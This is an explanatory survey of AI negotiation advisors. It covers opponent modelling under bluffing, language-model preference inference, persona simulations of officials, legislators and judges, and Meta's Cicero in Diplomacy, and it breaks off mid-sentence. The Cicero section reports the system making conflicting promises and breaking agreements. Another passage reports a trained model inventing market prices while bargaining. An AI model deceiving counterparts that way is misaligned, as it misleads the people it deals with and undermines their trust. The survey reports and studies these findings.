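Suppose the supplier's factory is full, so it mainly needs a late delivery date. It expects the buyer to push for a lower price and wants a large concession in return for agreeing to one. For two rounds it holds firm on price and gives up a few days on delivery. An advisor using the figures above is now 94% sure, wrongly, that the supplier cares most about price. When the supplier then cuts its price and asks for two extra months in return, the advisor will report that the supplier has given up what matters most to it.

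An advisor that allows for bluffing has to raise the second probability, which is the chance of seeing this move from a supplier who cares most about delivery. Suppose it estimates that two out of three such suppliers would bluff, and that bluffers act exactly like suppliers who care most about price. The second probability is then 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.15 = 0.45, and one observation raises the probability that the supplier cares most about price to only 0.57.

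Watching a supplier for longer barely helps. One that bluffs once will presumably keep bluffing, so a repeat of the same move is weak evidence against a bluff.

| Probability that price matters most | At the start | After one such move | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor ignores bluffing | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| Advisor expects two in three to bluff | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

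The probability in the second row never rises above 0.60, however many rounds the talks last. If the advisor expects every such supplier to bluff, the probability stays at 0.50. A counterpart who knows about the model can therefore defeat it by making the offers that a different kind of counterpart would make. A more capable AI system faces the same limit, because both kinds of counterpart make the same offers. It can do better only by finding other evidence, such as news about how busy the supplier's factory is.

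Hindriks and Tykhonov point out that an agent can notice when it is learning nothing, because the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers stay roughly equal. An advisor that ignores bluffing gets no such warning when a counterpart bluffs well, because its probabilities quickly settle on one answer.

Bluffing through offers carries a risk, because the other side can accept them. If a buyer believes this supplier, it may offer the full price for delivery next week, a deal the supplier badly wants to avoid. The supplier's answer would be much better evidence of what it wants than another round of holding firm.

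### Reading preferences from what people say

Two programs can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, but Baarslag and colleagues note that two people may exchange as few as ten. People make up for the small number of offers by talking, but before language models, software could do little with what they said.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, April 2026) extends the Bayesian method to what parties say. A language model reduces each statement to a target and a stance, such as "price" and "prefers". The method assumes that the more weight a party gives an issue, the more likely it is to speak up for it. In the supplier example, price has a weight of 2/3 under the price hypothesis and 1/3 under the alternative, so a statement that price is important is twice as likely under the price hypothesis. If the supplier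 says this while making its first offer, the probability of the price hypothesis rises to 0.89 instead of 0.80.

The calculation multiplies the evidence from the supplier's words by the evidence from its offer, which treats them as independent signs of the same preference. That is reasonable if the supplier is honest, but a bluffing supplier chooses its words to match its offers, so the method treats one bluff as two separate pieces of evidence.

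Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated negotiation over a sports facility, in which GPT-4.1 played all six parties. The parties had 24 rounds to settle five issues, and only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The researchers ran each method 500 times, first with only the lead party estimating the others' preferences and then with every party doing so. Without any preference estimation, all six parties agreed in 37% of runs.

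| Method | All six agree, lead party estimates | All six agree, everyone estimates | Lead party's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, offers only | 45% | 56% | 189 |
| Bayes' rule, offers and words | 46% | 62% | 159 |
| GPT-4.1 guesses the scores directly | 40% | 32% | 163 |

Adding words to offers made the estimates somewhat more accurate on average, but the offers-only method estimated the mayor's preferences best. When only the lead party was estimating, which is the closest case to an advisor that serves one principal, adding words made almost no difference to agreement. When everyone estimated, adding words raised agreement by six points, which is a borderline result with 500 runs of each method.

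GPT-4.1's direct guesses were about as accurate as the best method's, yet when every party relied on them, the parties agreed less often than with no estimates. Konishi and colleagues suggest this happened because the errors in GPT-4.1's guesses were spread less evenly across the parties than their own method's errors. The difference in spread was small, so this may not be the whole explanation. A stronger model might not need the formula, but the experiment didn't test this because it used only GPT-4.1.

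The method also assumes that statements are broadly truthful, and Konishi and colleagues leave bluffing to future work. That assumption suits untrained language models better than it suits people. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a Microsoft study from August, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, haggle over second-hand goods. Before extra training, 52.7% of its messages as a buyer revealed its target price. After it learned from example negotiations, only 1.0% did, and the share that cited market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The game supplied no market prices, so the model was making some of them up, which Hua and colleagues regard as a flaw. An advisor that works well against a forthcoming, untrained AI may therefore do much worse once the other side has trained its AI.

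### Mistaking the principal's priorities for the counterpart's

Konishi and colleagues could score their estimates because they used an existing simulated negotiation that specifies every party's true preferences. In *Mind or Message?* (September 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues also had access to true preferences, which they used to find out what goes wrong when a language model infers what a counterpart wants.

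The researchers generated 40 job offers and supply contracts, each with five issues. Each side had a private table of the points it would get for every possible term. On some issues the sides could gain by trading concessions, and on one issue both wanted the same thing. Models from two language model families, which the paper does not name, then held 160 negotiations.

The models reached a deal 96.2% of the time, usually within about six turns. But the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available, and 76.6% of deals missed the best result on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. A random choice among the deals both sides would accept would have lost 24.1% and missed that result about as often. People also tend to assume conflict where there is none, so these failures may partly reflect a habit the models share with human negotiators.

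To test what the models had understood, Li and colleagues gave a single model 2,880 questionnaires, or probes, based on fixed transcripts. In each probe, they showed it a transcript and one side's private points, and asked what the other side wanted. In the basic version, the model took the place of one of the negotiators and identified the other side's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did no better in a negotiator's place than as an outsider reading the transcript.

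Other probes changed one thing and kept the rest of the evidence the same. The most revealing one changed the reader's own stake. An outside reader identified a party's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own private points matched that party's priorities, but only 51.6% of the time when they ran the other way. The model was filling gaps in the evidence with its own priorities, which helped only when they matched the party's. Rewriting the other side's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by just 5.3 percentage points, and describing the other side as senior or junior made no difference.

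Projecting the principal's priorities onto the counterpart is an awkward fault in an advisor, because the principal will normally tell it what they want. The fault does the most damage when the two sides have different priorities, which is also when they have the most to gain from trading. Li and colleagues suggest making the system commit to a view of the counterpart before it sees its own side's interests, but they have not tested this. An auditor can check any system for the fault by giving it an old transcript twice, changing only the principal's priorities, and seeing whether its description of the counterpart changes.

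The model was also poor at estimating the other side's limit. Each side's reservation value was 30 points out of a possible 100, and the estimates were off by an average of 22.9. They were probably too high in nearly every case, because calling the other side senior raised the estimates by 1.1 points and the error by almost as much. A principal who relied on such an estimate would tend to offer too much or give up on a possible deal. The model's confidence was also a poor indicator of accuracy, averaging 0.537 when the model identified the top priority correctly and 0.520 when it did not.

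All these readings came from one unnamed model, so they can't show how common the fault is or whether the best current systems have it. Li and colleagues told some of the negotiators that they could misrepresent their priorities, and the deals were not reliably worse. That comparison measured the value of the deals, so it doesn't show how well a language model detects a bluff.

### Knowing a counterpart's mind and predicting its next move

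GPT-5.4, a much more recent model than GPT-4.1, had a related difficulty in a simpler setting. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) describes tests based on a form of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents were programs. Most of them learned from the other player's choices, and the researchers could see exactly what each learning program predicted the other player would do next.

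GPT-5.4 had to estimate that expectation from the record of play, and had trouble doing so. Over 216 predictions, its average squared error was more than twice what it would have been if it had answered "50%" every time. In a separate test of 54 decisions, it picked the best option 66.7% of the time using its own estimates, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers replaced them with the opponent's true expectations.

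When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the opponent's next-move probabilities almost perfectly, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. A predictor trained specifically on this game did better with the same histories, so they contained at least some of the information needed. Stronger models therefore have room to improve here, unlike in the case of a perfect bluff. It is uncertain how much this applies to negotiation, because the opponents were algorithms that never spoke and the test of supplied beliefs covered only six matches.

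An advisor can get better results without accurately judging what its counterpart expects. In the same study, Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. It then played better against the opponent it had trained on, but its reports of what opponents expected were still less accurate than making the same guess every time.

A model can also infer what a counterpart wants and still fail to predict what it will do. Hua and colleagues asked their small model, before any training, to infer its counterpart's preferences and to predict how the counterpart would respond to its next move. It got the preferences right 61.8% of the time and the response right about 54% of the time. These are different tasks, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean much by itself, but predicting the response may be harder. A buyer who knows that a supplier cares most about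 price still doesn't know whether it will accept 75, ask for 80 or walk out.

Hua and colleagues then trained the model on negotiations in which GPT-5.2 had written out both its reading of the counterpart and its prediction of the response. The model's accuracy on responses rose by about 30 points, while its accuracy on preferences rose only to between 63% and 71%. The trained versions that predicted responses better also got better deals. Accuracy on preferences had little relationship to deal quality, which fits Cosentino and colleagues' finding that knowing a counterpart's priorities need not improve the deal. But accuracy on preferences hardly varied between versions, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

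These measurements come from a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models bargain better. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708 across the study's six games, compared with about 0.62 for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 0.389 for the untrained small model. The study did not test whether GPT-5.5 scored higher because it predicted its counterparts better or because it bargained more firmly.

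Buyers of these systems can test predictions of a counterpart's next move more easily than descriptions of what it wants. Baarslag and colleagues recommend checking both how accurate an opponent model is and whether it improves results. Outside a laboratory, nobody can check a list of preferences for accuracy, because the counterpart never reveals how much it truly values each issue. But its offers are recorded, so a company with transcripts of old negotiations can give a system the first half of each one, ask what the other side did next, and count how often the system is right.

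## Simulating a named leader, an official or a voting bloc

In a persona simulation, a language model answers questions as a particular person or type of person. This is easier to use but harder to check than an opponent model, which reduces a counterpart to a few numerical weights. For example, an analyst can ask a simulated president how he would react if sanctions on his oil exports ended, and read a reply in something like his own style.

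### Building a persona and questioning it

In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) built personas of 17 of the 19 members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. They collected 883 documents, including speeches, testimony and meeting transcripts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split these into 24,333 short statements of position, each tied to one member and one date.

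Each persona is GPT-4o-mini with the member's biography in its instructions and access to that member's statements. When someone asks it a question, software finds the few statements closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt. The researchers also put a short briefing before each question with the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates. Users can change the briefing to explore a different scenario.

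The statements distinguish one member from another better than the biography does. The researchers put the same 30 questions to every persona and trained a classifier to identify which one had answered. When the prompts included only a biography, the classifier was right 13% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Adding the three closest statements to each prompt raised its accuracy to 48%.

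The simulation gives the user a plausible answer but doesn't show how likely the real person is to act that way. Researchers writing for the Harvard Ash Center give the same warning about AI versions of poll respondents. Repeating the simulation doesn't supply a probability either. If a simulated minister refuses an offer in nine runs out of ten, someone still has to find many past questions on which nine runs in ten agreed and count how often the real minister did what those runs predicted.

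### The CIA's virtual leaders

The CIA has the best-known persona simulation. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, reports that the agency spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual foreign presidents and prime ministers. The tool supports the agency's long-standing work of profiling leaders from secret intelligence and public sources. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how cheaply and quickly the agency had put it into use.

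Nover points out in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA did not say what technology the chatbot uses, whether contractors helped, or how it protects conversations that are probably classified. The agency has also published no record of how often leaders did what the chatbot's imitations of them predicted.

The CIA may have tested the tool in secret, and it is unusually well placed to do so because it sometimes learns what leaders say in private. But few of a president's decisions are alike, so even the CIA would struggle to build a long record. The public evidence comes from people who repeatedly decide similar questions and leave a record of each decision.

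### Thirty-two interest rate decisions

A fair test of a persona uses decisions made after the model's training data ends and compares the persona's predictions with those of a simple rule, such as assuming the person will repeat their last decision. Helm and Dassori tested several methods of predicting whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates at 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025.

| Method | Correct out of 32 |
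|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 15 |
| Statistical model using the economic figures alone | 16 |
| Ask each persona how it would vote | 17 |
| Index built from the personas' answers | 22 |
| Repeat the committee's last decision | 25 |

Most users would naturally ask the personas how they would vote, but this barely beat predicting no change every time. The personas' answers did contain useful information, though extracting it took more work. For the index, the researchers measured how closely the answers to their 30 questions resembled typical statements by a hawk, who favors higher rates, or a dove, who favors lower ones. They then averaged the scores across the committee and used a classifier to turn the result into a forecast.

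Repeating the last decision still did better, although its lead of three meetings out of 32 could be luck. That rule always fails when the committee changes course, which is when a forecast is most valuable. The index predicted two of the seven changes of course, but none of the six cuts. Helm and Dassori suggest that a committee making a small cut sounds much like one holding rates at a high level, so a single hawk–dove scale can't separate them.

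GPT-4o-mini's training data ends in late 2023, so it may include some of the earlier outcomes. For meetings after that, the index was no more accurate than always predicting no change. It may be more useful for spotting gradual shifts, because its level tended to lead the interest rate by about nine months, and this pattern held after the cutoff.

The personas' source material can also include information that was not yet available at the time being simulated. The committee publishes its meeting transcripts after five years. When Helm and Dassori let the personas read them as if they were public from the day of the meeting, accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.75. An auditor should therefore ask when each document became available, as well as when its author wrote or said it.

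*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result, with correct predictions for 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. But its system uses three general types of member, such as the "regional pragmatist", rather than imitating named members. It also uses the odds that financial markets put on each decision shortly before the meeting. Hou and colleagues compare the system with earlier models and a linear regression, but not with those odds alone. Predicting a repeat of the last decision each time would have been correct for 12 meetings. The system also runs on GPT-4o, whose training data may cover some of the meetings. Hou and colleagues argue, but don't test, that their agents reason from current data rather than recall the past.

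None of this shows how well a persona captures private behavior. A persona built from speeches may reproduce the speaker's bluffs along with their style. Researchers could test this with the Fed's meeting transcripts, which are released after a delay. They could build a persona from a member's speeches alone, using a model trained before the transcripts came out, and compare its answers with what the member said in the closed meetings. Helm and Dassori instead gave the transcripts to the personas as source material.

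### Legislators and the pull of the party line

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, ran a larger test with a model whose training data ended before the votes. The test covered 710 members, 47 important votes in 2024 and 27,770 individual decisions. For each decision, the model received a short description of the member and the speeches that the political groups' representatives gave on the proposal, with names removed.

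The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed votes and false alarms. The best model, a version of Llama 3, scored 0.793. Predicting "for" every time would score 0.666, because 77% of the votes were in favor. The model's improvement is real, but this baseline is weak. A stronger one would assume that all members vote the way their own group's speaker argued.

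The models gave the same answer in all three runs 87.1% of the time. In the other cases, about one in eight, running the simulation again could have given a different answer. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) lists this instability among the known faults of political simulations, along with sensitivity to prompt wording.

The best model almost never predicted an abstention, and it did worst on groups at the far left and far right. When Kreutner and colleagues removed the personas and asked the model to vote, it supported 43 of the 47 proposals. To simulate a radical member, it therefore had to depart from this default, and it often failed to do so.

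Another of their experiments matters more to anyone hoping to change votes. They had the model rewrite the speeches to argue the opposite side, and the F1 score of the version they tested fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. The model was apparently predicting mostly from who the member was, and the most useful detail was the national party. Simulated members on the political extremes did switch to "against" more often, but nobody knows how the real members would have reacted to the reversed speeches. As with the EU forecasts, predicting votes accurately doesn't show that a model can predict how a target will respond to a new argument.

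Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, built personas from lawmakers' tweets and predicted votes on 13 bills with a median accuracy of 0.87. On some bills, assuming that everyone followed their party would have been more accurate. For each bill, the method learned from about nine-tenths of the members' votes and predicted the rest. A lobbyist doesn't have those votes beforehand, and mainly wants to know who will break with the party.

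Simulating a party can also hide disagreements among its members. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a Swiss project that builds a separate agent for each lawmaker from legislative records from 2003 to 2023, then connects the agents into a model of the party. The researchers used twelve proposals put to popular votes between 2024 and 2026 to study whether the agents' joint statements captured a party's range of views better than its official communications. Capturing that range would help identify potential dissenters, but the study doesn't test whether the agents can predict who will dissent.

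### Judges who depart from their reputations

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) describes a statistical model that forecasts US Supreme Court decisions without using a persona. Using only information available before each decision, the model got 70.2% of case outcomes right over nearly two centuries. Always predicting that the party bringing the appeal will win is right about 66% of the time, according to the newsletter Legalytics.

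*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual accuracy measures overstated their skill, because much of their accuracy came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment. Justice Sonia Sotomayor responded to AI forecasts of the court by saying "we're way too predictable" (Washington Examiner, *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*). But the tested models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the court settled on narrow technical grounds.

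National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) gave three commercial legal AI systems the papers in Okello Chatrie's case and published their predictions twelve days before the Court ruled. Police had identified Chatrie as a robbery suspect by obtaining Google's location data on phones near the scene. Fourteen of the 15 appeals judges had ruled against him, but all three systems predicted that he would win, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment. The vote was 6–3, according to Macdonald's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (2026).

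The systems picked the right side of the main question, though none predicted the vote count correctly. Anyone who always predicts a win for the party that appeals would also have picked the right side. The lawyers who ran the experiment stressed that a single case with one run per system can't establish reliability. Publishing the forecast in advance is still good practice, because it ensures that the systems couldn't have read about the decision.

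### What parties can learn from simulated voters

A voting bloc seems easier to simulate than a named leader because individual errors might average out, unless the model makes the same error for everyone. Adding detail to simulated voters can also make them less accurate. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes simulated US presidential elections in which language models wrote the voters' descriptions. The more detail the models added, the further the results moved to the left, until the Democratic candidate won every state. The same drift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, although the models had presumably seen the real results.

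Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, set out when political parties can reasonably use AI focus groups. Their advice depends mainly on what the party wants to know. Novelli and colleagues say that no simulation can replace people when a party wants to learn how people make sense of an issue together, including which arguments they take up from each other and what they come to regard as common sense. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily and drift out of character, and minority opinions disappear.

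A party can use simulation more safely to compare versions of a message or to look for weak points in a plan. How far it should trust the results depends on how serious a mistake would be and on how much real voter data went into the simulation. An invented persona may be good enough for an internal brainstorm. For the most consequential decisions, simulation can suggest what to test on real people but cannot replace that test. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli said, for example, that a party should not rely on a simulated focus group to decide whether to join an alliance with another party.

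He also said that language models imitate average behavior well and outliers badly. A campaign needs the outliers, because they are often the people who change other people's minds.

These recommendations are the researchers' judgment, based on faults that others have documented. The researchers have not tested them on a campaign. Human focus groups are also a weak standard. They usually have six to ten participants, not chosen at random, and one loud person can dominate. Some voters hide their support for an unpopular party from the rest of the group. But human groups are expensive to repeat, whereas a party faction can rerun a simulated one until it produces the answer the faction wants. Novelli and colleagues call this "results shopping". A leader who receives simulated results from a faction should ask how many simulations it ran and see all of them.

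### Rehearsing against an imitation

Practicing against a simulation can help a negotiator even if it doesn't predict what the other side will do, as long as it raises difficulties the negotiator would otherwise have missed. The lawyer Neal Katyal says that an AI system he used to prepare for a hearing "predicted the contours of the very argument I would face". *Facts & Fictions* (2026), by researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, discusses his claim and describes their own test of AI as a practice partner.

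*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 62 Supreme Court cases and had language models play particular justices questioning a lawyer. To test how well the questions covered the real hearing, the researchers ran all nine simulated justices three times on each of 30 sections of transcript. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues that came up, but the best covered only 41% completely. The simulated questioning is useful preparation for a lawyer who can't afford to hire former judges, although its questions were mostly of one or two types and varied less than those of real justices.

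The simulated justices were much worse at objecting. Zhang and colleagues inserted lawyers who behaved absurdly, for example by giving up their own case and arguing for the other side. The simulated justices challenged this less than 10% of the time, and challenged rude or improper behavior less than 40% of the time. A negotiator who rehearses against such a system could wrongly learn that a terrible move works. The models tested are no longer the newest, so a buyer should repeat this check on the system they are considering, which takes only a few minutes.

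*Russia–Ukraine Peace & Stability* (Taylor, 2026) describes a negotiation game that GPT helped design but in which people play all six sides, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States and China. Taylor, a retired defense analyst, created it in a few hours, after American envoys visited Moscow and Kyiv in early September. GPT helped him work out the rules and draft the materials. Each side gets a one-page brief on its interests and weaknesses. The players bargain over twelve issues, such as territory, sanctions and frozen Russian assets, through eight turns that each stand for about a month.

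The game separates a government's decision to make a commitment from whether the commitment works. If China offers Ukraine something in return for a concession, only the player representing Ukraine can accept. If the parties agree on a reconstruction plan, the players estimate the chance that it will attract private investment, and a dice roll determines whether it does. Negotiators can therefore discover that a deal everyone signed would fail in the third month.

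A user could easily have a persona play Ukraine and rerun the game a hundred times. This would produce many possible sequences of events to think about, which is an advantage over a game that takes six teams a full day. But how often the simulated Ukraine accepted a ceasefire would not be reliable evidence of what the real Ukraine would do, because the personas have not been shown to predict political choices of this kind.

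Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play wargames as professionals do. Her main reason is that people are odd, both individually and in organizations. They hold grudges, prefer some colleagues to others and forget things. They also care about survival in a way that a model pursuing an assigned goal may not. A language model's extensive knowledge also makes it less realistic, since no real official can recall so much.

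Part of this objection applies to human players too, since a retired diplomat playing Vladimir Putin doesn't share Putin's grudges. An analyst can tell a persona that its character resents a rival or has forgotten an earlier promise, but only if the analyst already knows this and how much it matters. Organizations pose the same problem. A simulation of "the company" would omit Frank, the new hire who might have accepted a poor contract to keep his job, unless someone knew about him. The missed abstentions and the predicted ideological splits on narrow rulings suggest that Cohen has identified a real weakness, but they don't show that it is permanent.

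### Why a good imitation is misleading

People may trust a persona because it sounds right. Kreutner and colleagues cite research finding that people often judge a language model's imitation of a politician more authentic than the politician's own answers. In the moot court study, raters chose the best simulator's questions as more realistic in 55.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half, against 41.1% for the justices' actual remarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the justices' procedural remarks, which look dull next to a pointed question. The same simulators would also let a lawyer argue for the wrong side, a flaw that the realism ratings did not detect.

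Helm and Dassori also tested how closely the Fed personas resembled the real members. They gave the personas the opening words of statements to complete, and a classifier could hardly tell the results from the members' real positions. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the imitations and the one-sentence summaries that stood for the real positions, so some of the resemblance came from using the same model for both. In the congressional study, which used real tweets, the classifier was no better at separating imitations from real tweets than at separating two batches of real tweets for 16 of 100 lawmakers.

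A model can learn a leader's style from speeches that contain little evidence about what the leader would decide. An analyst who has studied the leader for years is likely to recognize the voice and may take that as a sign that the model's answer is right. None of these studies measured how much a convincing imitation raises its user's confidence.

Analysts can write down their own forecast before consulting the simulation, then record its forecast and a baseline forecast that the person or bloc will act as they did last time. After a few dozen decisions, they will know whether consulting the simulation improves their judgment or only makes them more confident in it.

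## Planning moves from a model of the other side

A buyer who knows what a supplier wants and roughly how it reacts to offers still has to plan what to offer. AI systems have failed at this planning even when their model of the other side was accurate.

### From predicted replies to a choice

For each move its principal could make, a planner predicts how the counterpart would reply and works out what each reply would be worth to the principal. It chooses the move with the best average result before writing the message.

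Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a machine, and its advisor is comparing three offers. If the seller makes a counteroffer, the advisor expects the two sides to settle at the price in the fifth column. If the seller leaves, the buyer gains nothing.

| Offer | Seller accepts | Seller counters | Seller leaves | Price after a counteroffer | Average gain to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 82 | 12.8 |
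| 78 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 84 | 17.4 |
| 85 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 88 | 14.9 |

For the offer of 78, the calculation is:

0.5 × 22 + 0.4 × 16 + 0.1 × 0 = 17.4

The advisor should therefore recommend 78, but this depends heavily on the predicted replies. If the seller takes offense more easily than the advisor thinks, and would accept 78 only 30% of the time, counter 30% and leave 40%, the offer is worth 11.4. The buyer would then do better to offer 85.

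The message can also spoil a good choice. If the buyer offers 78 and adds that it has a little room to go higher, the seller will probably counter. The buyer can leave out the remark about going higher without lying.

Most of the difficulty is in the fifth column, because each counteroffer starts another round in which the buyer has to choose again. The number of possible sequences soon becomes too large to check, so every practical system has to simplify the problem.

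### How Cicero linked its messages to a plan

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command European powers just before World War I and compete for territories called supply centers. Each turn, the players talk in private and then write secret orders that all take effect at once. Promises aren't binding, but players usually need allies to get ahead.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that Meta's system Cicero was the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level. Each turn, Cicero uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player will do. It then looks for orders that do well against those predictions, and revises the predictions to account for the other players doing the same. It keeps the predictions close to how people play, because assuming perfect opponents would lead it to misjudge human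 ones.

Cicero then chooses which moves to discuss. If it is playing England and plans to support a German move into Sweden, its language model receives England's support order and Germany's move, and writes a message to Germany proposing them. Filters discard drafts that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal something that would hurt Cicero's position. Cicero updates the plan as the conversation continues.

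In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta's researchers kept deceptive examples out of Cicero's training data and described their goal as dialogue that was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Other researchers then found messages that did not fit this description. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that have misled people, describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea and then promised England that it would help defend the sea. Cicero also attacked Russia, breaking an agreement between them.

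Cicero's design partly explains this. A message has to match Cicero's plan only when it is sent, and if the plan later changes, the recipient may never find out. The filters also stop Cicero from warning a player it is about to attack, so its messages can all be true and still mislead that player. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive for this kind of reason. It defines deception by what a system leads people to accept, not by what its builders intended. A change of plan doesn't easily explain the North Sea case, though, because the promises to Germany and England conflicted from the start.

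Cicero seems to have broken promises less often than people do. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games in which two to four people played and Cicero filled the remaining seats. Software that compared players' promised moves with their actual moves flagged broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. About half of the flags were wrong, so these figures are rough.

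The human players knew that Cicero was playing, and they trusted it less than they trusted each other. They suspected lies in 14.4% of its messages and 7.1% of each other's. They sent Cicero only about twice as many messages as they sent each other, but they marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 45 to each other.

A principal who wants an honest advisor therefore needs a rule that every message must match the current plan and another for what the advisor should tell people when the plan changes.

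### How much talking helped Cicero win

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it wasn't especially persuasive. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players for their intended orders before discussion began. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the player then made a suggested move that was not in those orders. Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's attempts to persuade each other.

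The researchers also had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with three of the seven copies able to send messages. Depending on the game, these three used ordinary language, exchanged only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The better of the first two methods gained them an average of 0.2 supply centers over random messages, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centers.

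Copies of Cicero persuaded each other only 7.0% of the time, so this test may understate the value of talking to people. The study also didn't test a silent Cicero against people. Still, both results suggest that Cicero won mostly through tactics. This makes its record a weak guide to negotiation, because a Diplomacy player can seize territory without anyone's consent, but a buyer needs the seller to agree.

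### Why informed sellers gave ground

The car negotiation that Cosentino and colleagues ran in May 2026 involved no board game, so the outcome depended entirely on the offers. Even so, knowing the buyer's priorities didn't help the sellers.

The models' instructions described the other side's critical items as leverage, never to be conceded for free. To see what went wrong, the researchers compared each offer with the same side's previous one. They measured whether it moved toward the other side's priorities as the model had estimated them, and whether it also improved the terms on the model's own top priorities, since a good trade does both. On turns when a model conceded something, the terms on its own top priorities typically stayed the same or got worse. When only one side had the information, that side tended to get less in return for its concessions.

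Most of the sellers' losses came from terms other than price. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price, within $1,000, as sellers who got their way. Price made up 17% of the buyer's score, while terms like these made up more than half.

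The final price mostly followed the first price named and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price.

Requiring both sides to name a "give" and an "ask" before each offer did not make the deals more efficient, apparently because the two sides' plans could clash. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's undid the buyer's. Among informed models, the requirement also raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20%.

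Cosentino and colleagues ran the experiment with Qwen3-235B, using 100 negotiations per condition, and repeated it with DeepSeek-R1. Each cell below gives the buyer's average score, the seller's average score and the share of talks that failed.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 / 0.446 / 13% | 0.640 / 0.411 / 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 / 0.440 / 12% | 0.627 / 0.448 / 5% |
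| Seller only | 0.719 / 0.402 / 22% | 0.710 / 0.395 / 10% |
| Both | 0.729 / 0.419 / 14% | 0.681 / 0.440 / 8% |

With both models, telling only the seller raised the buyer's score but not the seller's. With DeepSeek-R1, telling only the buyer seemed to help the seller, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The averages appear to cover only completed deals, because the reported standard errors are too small to include failed talks as zeros. If failures are counted as zeros, buyers with Qwen3 average about 0.56 whether or not the seller is informed, so their gain disappears, and informing the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's gain remains.

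The instructions may have made the sellers too willing to concede. Both sides read that making a deal was important and that any deal above their walk-away point was better than none. Each side's walk-away point was the worst contract the rules allowed, so a seller had little reason to hold out. A real seller with another customer waiting might bargain harder. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3's buyers received them too and tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted.

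### Letting a solver choose the offer

A language model can choose an offer with the help of other software. In *ASTRA*, Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025) combined GPT-4o with a linear programming solver, software that maximizes a weighted sum within set limits. They tested it on a negotiation in which two campers divide three kinds of supplies.

ASTRA first estimates the counterpart's priorities and uses them to score its last two offers, which shows whether it is becoming greedier or more generous. The language model then sets a number, λ, and the solver looks for the division of supplies that maximizes:

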